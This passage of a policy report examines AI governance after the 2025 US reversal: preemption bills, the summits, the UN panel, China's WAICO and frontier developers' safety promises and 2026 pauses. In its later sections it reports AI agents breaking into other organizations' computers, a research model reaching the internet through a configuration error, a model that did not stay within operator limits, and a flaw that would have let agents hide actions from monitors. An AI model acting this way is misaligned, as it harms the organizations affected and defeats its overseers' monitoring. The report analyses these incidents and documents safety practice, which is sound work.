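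In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

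By then the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could still veto what it passes. In early December 2026, no federal statute preempted the state frontier laws.

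People can support a single national rule without being hostile to safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December debate in which the industry representative Matt Schruers argued that conflicting state definitions and requirements are hardest on small companies. His trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that comes from the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The concern about small companies also largely does not apply to frontier laws, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

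At the same debate, Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but not that states should have to wait for it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. His objection is strongest if Congress blocks state rules without adopting equivalent ones, and much weaker if it passes a law at least as strict as California's.

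### Imitation and competitiveness

The table lists the main decisions. "Before" and "after" refer to January 2025. The last column gives officials' stated reason or, where they gave none, the immediate cause.

| Rule | Result | Before or after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU liability proposal | Dropped | After; stalled before | No agreement among governments |
| EU duties for frontier models | Kept, with fines possible from August 2026 | Adopted before; applied after | Timetable set in 2024 |
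| EU duties for high-risk uses | Weakened by delay | After; simplification drive began before | Late standards and authorities; competitiveness |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Strengthened | After | Protection of women and children |
| British frontier bill | Not introduced | Promised before; delayed after | Plans for a broader bill; press reports cite alignment with Washington |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Kept, with fines suspended at first | Passed before; applied after | Time for companies to adjust |
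| Japan's AI law | New law without penalties | Drafted before; passed after | Promotion of AI; existing laws |
| Canada's AI bill | Lapsed and not revived | Lapsed before; abandoned after | Suspension of Parliament; economic priorities |
| California and New York frontier laws | Strengthened | After | Catastrophic risk; federal inaction |
| Utah frontier bill | Failed | After | White House opposition |
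| Colorado's AI Act | Weakened | After; governor's doubts came before | Burden on companies |

Outside Britain and Utah, governments that weakened their AI rules mostly relaxed those on how banks, employers and other organizations use AI. Worries about domestic competitiveness explain this pattern better than imitation of the United States does. Imitation would have meant relaxing frontier rules, because the reporting duty that Trump ended in January 2025 applied to frontier developers. Rules on the use of AI affect thousands of local companies that can complain to their own government, while frontier rules affect only a handful of developers, nearly all of them based in the United States.

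The American reversal may have influenced even governments that left their rules unchanged. Frontier models became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face made rules for them more popular, so governments might have tightened their rules further if the United States had not changed course. The British bill is the best candidate for a law that would exist without the reversal.

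The two explanations also overlap. European leaders' concern about competitiveness is largely a concern about falling behind the United States, and each time the United States drops a rule, their own rules look like a greater disadvantage. The reversal probably strengthened those already calling for simpler rules. This gives the pessimists some support on Europe's high-risk rules and more on Britain. The skeptics were right that much of the retreat had domestic causes, but their account does not explain why American states passed new laws on frontier AI.

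Washington had more success making specific demands than setting an example. Canada scrapped its digital tax after Trump suspended trade talks, and Utah's Senate let a bill die after a letter from the White House. European enforcement may be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. Changing the AI Act again would require the Commission to persuade Parliament and the member states, but it can decide on its own not to fine an American developer and may never have to explain that decision.

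## Whether others took over the lead

International AI governance needs someone to convene governments, draft what they sign and decide which subjects come first, though a government can keep its own law on frontier models without an international leader. The United States had done part of this work before 2025. It chaired the testing institutes' network, sponsored the UN's first resolution on AI and obtained the first set of promises from frontier developers. Britain had started the summits, so the United States left a smaller gap than its weight in the industry suggests.

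Others were willing to lead. India hosted a summit with more signatories than the one in Paris, the UN set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and China founded a new international organization. Such efforts may be substitutes, which serve the same function as the departing leader, or rivals, which serve a different function and compete for the same ministers, diplomats and money. Both hold meetings, gain members and issue declarations, so it is impossible to distinguish them by counting these activities.

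The participants' actions on frontier models are a better guide to whether others took over the lead. The United States had mainly contributed work on severe risks from these models, ways to test for them, and promises from the companies that build them. Britain partly replaced this contribution by taking over the testing institutes' network. A forum that helps poorer countries use AI may do more good than any of this, but it does not replace the American work on frontier models.

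### The summits after Paris

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations adopted the final declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. China endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier.

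The declaration, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has seven themes: skills, social opportunity, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources and economic growth. Under most of them, the signatories took note of a platform, a charter or a set of principles that countries could choose to use. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear. In the closest passage, a short one on secure and trusted AI, the signatories state that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognize voluntary measures led by industry. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

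None of the earlier summits produced binding commitments either. The difference is in what governments were willing to say about severe risks and what companies promised to do about them.

| Summit | Severe risks in the governments' texts | Developers' promises | US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Several agreed to let governments test new models | All three signed |
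| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers planned to define thresholds for severe risk | Sixteen promised not to develop or release a model whose severe risks they could not keep below a threshold | US and UK signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
| Paris, 2025 | Brief reference to the earlier summits | No comparable new promises on safety | Only China signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Evidence about how people use AI | All three endorsed |

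Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that international texts on AI regularly pair opportunities with risks, citing the Bletchley warning as one example. The New Delhi text keeps the opportunities but drops most of the risks. Companies' commitments changed in the same direction. In Seoul, companies had accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to abandon a model. The New Delhi commitments described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) concern usage data, which could help labor ministries but would not delay any release.

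The change began before Washington reversed its policy. France had already turned the Paris agenda toward investment and jobs. Even earlier, Guey and colleagues' scores show the Seoul declaration of May 2024 giving more room to development than the Bletchley declaration, although the gap is small and the scoring is rough. The host of a summit largely chooses its subject, and India had its own good reasons to choose access and growth, since it has a very large population of potential users and no company at the frontier.

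The American endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the United States had returned to international work on AI safety. The administration objected to international bodies that might constrain American companies, and this text could not constrain anyone. The signatories also affirmed respect for national sovereignty, which the administration had been asking for.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement, and its one passage on security is vaguer than most of what Britain had previously written. Perhaps officials thought a second refusal would offend India for no gain. But if weak language on security had been the reason for refusing in Paris, Britain should have hesitated in New Delhi too. Because it signed, its wish to stay close to Washington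 now looks like a somewhat more important reason for the Paris refusal than it did at the time.

The summit series thus survived and even grew, but by 2026 it served a different purpose than it had at the start. In this report's terms, the New Delhi summit was a rival to the Bletchley summit, even though it belonged to the same series. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. A new host could return severe risks to the agenda, since nothing prevents the series from changing direction again.

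### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution setting the terms for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. American diplomats let it pass, though they were willing to object to another resolution that day. According to the United Nations meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, they demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

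On 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's forty members, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called both bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but distrusted the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank.

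This is the clearest case in which other governments went ahead over direct American opposition. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and a group that included Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close American partners. The margin slightly overstates support for the panel, because 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Supporting it also committed governments to very little, since the panel's role is limited to reviewing research and the dialogue's to discussion.

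The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the panel was appointed, took severe risks seriously. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, its main warnings were that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, that evidence is accumulating that some already do not, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel also concluded that the world's forty or more governance frameworks are fragmented and that people rarely check whether they work, as WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports. The first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

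The panel substitutes for one part of what the early summits did, which was to give governments a common account of the dangers. The scientific report on AI safety that the governments at Bletchley commissioned also does this, and its second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs that project and co-chairs the UN panel. The two overlap a good deal, but the UN panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, including countries that were not invited to Bletchley.

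The panel reviews existing studies, however, so it depends on what others test and publish. For example, its figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power match estimates published by Pilz and colleagues. There is often no public research on the dangerous abilities of unreleased models, and the American testing office appears to have stopped publishing its assessments a few weeks after the panel's report came out. A scientific panel can therefore replace American support for a shared diagnosis but not American access to the models.

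Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups met in Geneva for the dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

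Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, was disappointed by the meeting. He thought the participants agreed that AI needed governing but not on what governing it should achieve. American and Chinese representatives attended, he writes, but both were reluctant to make collective commitments. He contrasts AI with the internet, whose architects shared the principle that networks must be able to connect, even though democracies and autocracies have fought over privacy and censorship online. AI, in his view, has no equally simple shared aim. The comparison is a little generous to the internet, because connecting networks was in nearly everyone's commercial interest, while limits on frontier models would cost some of the participants money.

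The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement in an 18-page summary published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two as AI's promise for development and the unequal distribution of computing power, data and skills. Protecting children was another recurring theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The center sees the main difficulty as universal membership, which gives the forum legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

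The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Its organizers will be expected to seek common understandings on priority areas. The first meeting suggests that governments are more likely to reach them on access and child protection than on when a developer should hold back a model. The UN has produced a substitute for the scientific work, but its dialogue is so far closer to a rival to the diplomatic work than a replacement for it.

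#### The American exits of January 2026

Most of the 66 international bodies that the United States decided to leave in January 2026 had at most a marginal role in AI governance. They included UN Trade and Development, which advises poorer countries on technology policy, the UN University, whose researchers study AI governance, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has issued statements on AI and human rights. None of these three tests frontier models or sets rules for their developers. The panel and the dialogue were not on the list and could hardly have been, because the General Assembly created them and a country cannot resign from them separately. The exits may reduce the money and expertise available for AI work in developing countries, which would make Chinese offers of help more attractive.

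### China's new organization

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. China had set out much the same program in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so the American reversal cannot have been the source of the idea. The reversal may have given China a better moment to act, and the timing made the proposal look like an answer to Washington.

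Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The next day, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars and proposed cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

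By December 2026, WAICO could clearly show a signed agreement, a group of founders and a host city, which is more than the UN dialogue has, but it was not yet a working organization. Xinhua's account of the signing does not give the budget, voting rules, staff size or date the agreement takes effect, and those details will decide whether the new body can do much.

Guey and colleagues offer the most systematic attempt to place it. Besides membership and formal machinery, they scored the priorities of their fifteen instruments and institutions. They gave each document 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, then calculated

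orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU AI Act scores −2, the testing institutes' network −1, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. Guey and colleagues compare these scores with how broad each body's membership is. Only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine membership open to every country with a clear orientation toward sovereignty and development. Western bodies tend to ask members to share certain values, and none of the eight in the sample centers its work on development. The researchers conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organization to combine open membership with an orientation toward sovereignty and development.

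The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1 and look slightly pro-development. It also treats rights and safety as interchangeable. It cannot show whether a body neglects safety, because a document could reach WAICO's score of +2 with full marks for safety or with none. Similarly, the UN's score of zero could reflect strong emphasis on both groups of principles or little on either.

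There are also reasons to be cautious about the whole study. It is a draft from June 2026, written before the signing. Four of its five authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, three of them, including the first author, in the industrial engineering department. They may have found it easier to praise a Chinese government project than to criticize it. They also assessed WAICO from a founding statement, which is always broad, but several of the others from negotiated legal texts. To their credit, they gave WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery, the joint lowest score in the sample, and treated its lack of means as a main finding.

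They also predicted that most WAICO members would be developing countries, that the founding arrangements would set no political test for joining, and that few members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched by mostly rich democracies. The six founders that Xinhua names, out of 29, fit the first and third predictions fairly well, but they are a small sample chosen by a state news agency. China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Indonesia also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so joining WAICO has not meant leaving other forums.

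Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries coordinate. They favor the third, describing WAICO as "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". That is a sensible reading of its politics, but in function it still rivals what the United States had supplied, because its stated purpose is to share access to AI. The published accounts of its agreement include no provision for testing models or obtaining promises from developers.

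Chinese interest in safety is nevertheless real. The founding agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xi called for keeping AI under human control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, devotes a chapter to rapid technical change and major global risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They wanted the UN at the center of a global safety framework and mentioned WAICO only as one of several Chinese contributions.

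WAICO could become a partial substitute if China used it to open its own developers to outside examination. China has the second-largest group of companies near the frontier, and the Shanghai-based organization could give foreign testers earlier access to models such as Kimi K3, which nobody else can offer. China had shown no sign of doing this by the end of 2026, and it would fit poorly with the emphasis on sovereignty that attracts many of WAICO's members.

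### Why so few governments took up severe risks

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate. A warning about catastrophic risk addressed to companies in California does little for a health ministry that cannot afford computing power, but the ministry can use a training course or a cheaper model next year. Developing countries also make up most of the UN's membership, so any forum that gives every state an equal voice will tend to focus on access and development, regardless of who is US president.

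The two aims do not always compete. The UN panel pointed out that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit, and capacity-building could include the ability to test those systems. Kenya already belongs to the testing institutes' network. But China's offer in Shanghai was for training and seminars, and the platforms in New Delhi mostly concerned the spread and use of AI. Learning to use a model does not necessarily teach a country how it could be misused.

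This makes it doubtful that the American reversal was the main reason severe risks became a lower priority. A committed United States would have faced the same majority, though it might have insisted on a serious passage about these risks. At New Delhi, neither of the two governments with the strongest testing institutes made its signature conditional on such a passage. The American and British delegations of 2023 would probably not have accepted the same text so easily.

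Guterres came closest to proposing a full substitute for US leadership at the Geneva dialogue. According to a United Nations transcript, a co-chair of one session recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify that they meet them. This would cover testing, standards and scrutiny of developers. It would also need the cooperation of the United States, where most of those developers work and which had voted against even the scientific panel.

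## Whether developers became less restrained

None of the new forums took over getting promises from frontier AI companies. The Biden White House had obtained the first set in July 2023, and Britain and South Korea obtained a second in May 2024. Both sets were voluntary, so the companies could have quietly dropped them once Washington lost interest. Outsiders can check whether they did by looking at the companies' published safety policies, the safety reports they issue with new models, the access they give to outside testers, and their decisions to delay or withhold a model.

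### What the companies promised and delivered

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having internal and external testers attack their models to find dangers, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same subjects. Revoking Biden's executive order did not cancel the promises.

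The best count of whether companies kept their voluntary commitments stops at 31 December 2024, twenty days before the reversal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

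Some of those companies may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. The White House had created no way to check, which Wang and colleagues consider the main flaw in the scheme. Their scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it promised to do so.

The Seoul promises of May 2024 went further. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework had to set out what level of severe risk the company would find intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies' home governments, which for most signatories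 meant the Trump administration from January 2025, could advise on the thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish.

Many companies missed the deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. A month after the summit, xAI still had only a draft listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

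By then, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

American companies have the best record of publishing frameworks, though they should have the worst if the reversal had eased the pressure on companies. On METR's list, nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. The American companies were mostly larger, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written their frameworks before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Nvidia published later still.

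### More policies, weaker promises

Most of the frameworks committed the companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so unattainable criteria alone don't explain the low scores.

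The frameworks used their weakest wording for the most serious decisions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and often did not say who would decide. Several judged the danger of their own models relative to what competitors had already released. If every company does this, a careless release by one lowers the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some frameworks had become weaker in later versions, without a clear explanation.

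The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 four leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's revised framework, from April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share its concern. These views affect the institute's grades more than its account of the pledges, because the changes are in the companies' own documents.

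Companies' safety grades did not collapse overall. Seven companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition. Their average score rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.47 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. xAI's score fell by almost half, while most of the others rose a little. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions, so the difference in the average is too small to mean much.

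Meanwhile, law had begun to replace the Seoul promise as a reason for developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both call for them, and California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine may encourage developers to make vaguer promises.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a report with a major new model, called a system card or model card, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Three releases in 2025 led to accusations that companies had stopped bothering:

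- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, and said that the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier.
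- xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published a model card some six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly.

OpenAI had the best excuse, because the White House promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most powerful model. Google's excuse was weaker, because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever the company called the release. xAI never made the White House promises, but it had signed the ones in Seoul.

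A longer delay than Google's or xAI's occurred before the change of government. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while Biden was president, and published its system card that August, about a week after complaints began, which were no more than usual. The three later cases all came within six months of the change, but competition is a simpler explanation, since a company that waits for its safety team to finish writing may lose a few weeks to a rival. The reversal could have made companies less worried about being late, though nobody has produced evidence that it did. California's SB 53 now requires such a report on release, so a large developer that repeats the delay there risks a fine.

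### Access for outside testers

Government testing of unreleased models also began slowly. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The American and British institutes ran their first joint tests of unreleased models only in the second half of 2024.

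By 2026, both governments and nonprofits had more access to developers' systems. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI let outsiders look for faults in the systems that monitor its unreleased models and publish what they found, which is a bigger concession than any on record from 2024. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

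Companies still set the terms of outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found almost no case of a developer submitting its safety tests to a truly independent audit. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, which may make the testers reluctant to offend them. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing one model only after OpenAI's own staff had been using it widely for some time. Such delays matter more as companies rely on new models for their own research, because a model can then do damage before anyone outside has examined it.

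### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a document, and several rivals copied the idea. If a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

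The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes the general promise and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The strongest future measures, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

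Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations, but it sets a very high bar for that term: roughly, a model that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must then contain the risk as well as they do. Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival, where a promise to pause would be most useful and require the greatest sacrifice.

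In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They argue that a company is better off admitting that it will not pause than keeping a promise it expects to break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice when a model had become dangerous, because noticing could have forced it to stop. But they worry that rivals will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a harsher view among close observers, who think that Anthropic broke its word and that no developer's promises are now worth much.

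#### Competition or Washington?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, some of the later safeguards were too hard for a company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The post says that government action had been slow and that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It does not mention Trump or the revoked order.

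Other statements emphasized competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make promises unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement to Business Insider that cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The policy argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, but adds that this had not happened yet.

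Competition is the better-supported reason because Anthropic had written it into the policy before the reversal. The 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional and that Anthropic had not corrected the many people who misunderstood this.

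Anthropic's reference to politics also deserves some weight. Its original plan assumed that governments would be ready to act by the time the most demanding safeguards came due, and by early 2026 the company could see that the American government would not be. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Trump administration, so it had a motive to blame the administration. Keeping Biden's order would not have solved the problem, because the order never required Anthropic's rivals to match its safeguards, but the reversal removed the expectation that a stronger law would follow. This is the best evidence for the pessimists' claim that companies respond to rules they expect, though it comes from one company's explanation of its own decision.

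### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, developers took some precautions that their policies no longer clearly required. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave up sales of its best product before any known accident with the model.

The next cases followed the summer's accidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber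 risks* (2026), OpenAI cited the incident involving its agents and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework.

OpenAI said the costs and delays to its research were significant. It estimated that the new monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. It also said staff were expected to stop any work that set off a serious alarm unless they could rule out a real problem within thirty minutes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the slowdown with Meta, which was speeding up.

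Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

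OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits its operators had set. The 2024 record has nothing comparable. OpenAI held back a voice-copying tool that year and postponed a voice feature in ChatGPT, partly over safety, but neither was a leading model that the company considered too dangerous to sell.

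### What produced the restraint

The table gives the most likely reason for restraint, or the lack of it, in each case. The last column is a judgment about whether keeping the earlier American policy would have made a difference.

| Case | Cost to the developer | Most likely source | Did the reversal matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 2025 | Small | Seoul deadline, then European and Californian law | Little; most American signatories published |
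| Late safety reports, 2025 | None; delay saved time | Competition | Possibly, but OpenAI was also late in 2024 |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards, May 2025 | Moderate | Its own published policy | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's lost pledge, February 2026 | None; it kept its freedom to continue | Competition, then the political climate | Plausibly, as a secondary cause |
| Mythos withheld, 2026 | Large | Alarm at its own tests | No sign of it |
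| Fable 5 blocked for foreign users, June 2026 | Large but brief | Order from the Commerce Department | The same administration imposed it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Large, by OpenAI's account | Accidents and the companies' own alarm | No sign of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | Probably the largest | OpenAI's own tests | No sign of it |

The most encouraging case for supporters of voluntary promises came in May 2025, four months after Trump's return, when Anthropic added filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy called for them. Anthropic described the burden as reasonable, so the case shows that a company can keep a voluntary promise after a change of government when the burden is manageable.

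Staff and courts have also put pressure on developers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking to be allowed to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it examined, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. It also described a growing number of lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. The policy reversal did not affect these suits, but they mostly concern conversations with vulnerable users and have little to do with training runs. OpenAI did not cite staff pressure or liability as a reason for its August pause, though few companies would disclose either motive.

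Developers therefore made larger sacrifices in 2026 than in 2024, the opposite of what the pessimists expected. But the models had also become far more dangerous. Relative to the danger, a company that pauses for two weeks over a system that can break into other firms may be less cautious than one that delayed a voice feature for a month.

### Why a pause after an accident proves little

A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has many reasons to stop even without international governance. It has to find the fault, reassure customers and limit its legal exposure, and it may fear for its own systems.

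Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would pause after such an accident 90 percent of the time if the network had real power over it, and 80 percent of the time if the network had none. If someone initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, seeing a pause should raise their estimate that the network has power from 50 percent to only about 53 percent, because the developer would probably have paused either way.

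OpenAI chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again, and it needed no outside body's agreement. The network may deserve some credit because of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, since companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds of this kind. But OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, and Anthropic claims that its own policy inspired that framework, so rivals may have influenced OpenAI more than governments did.

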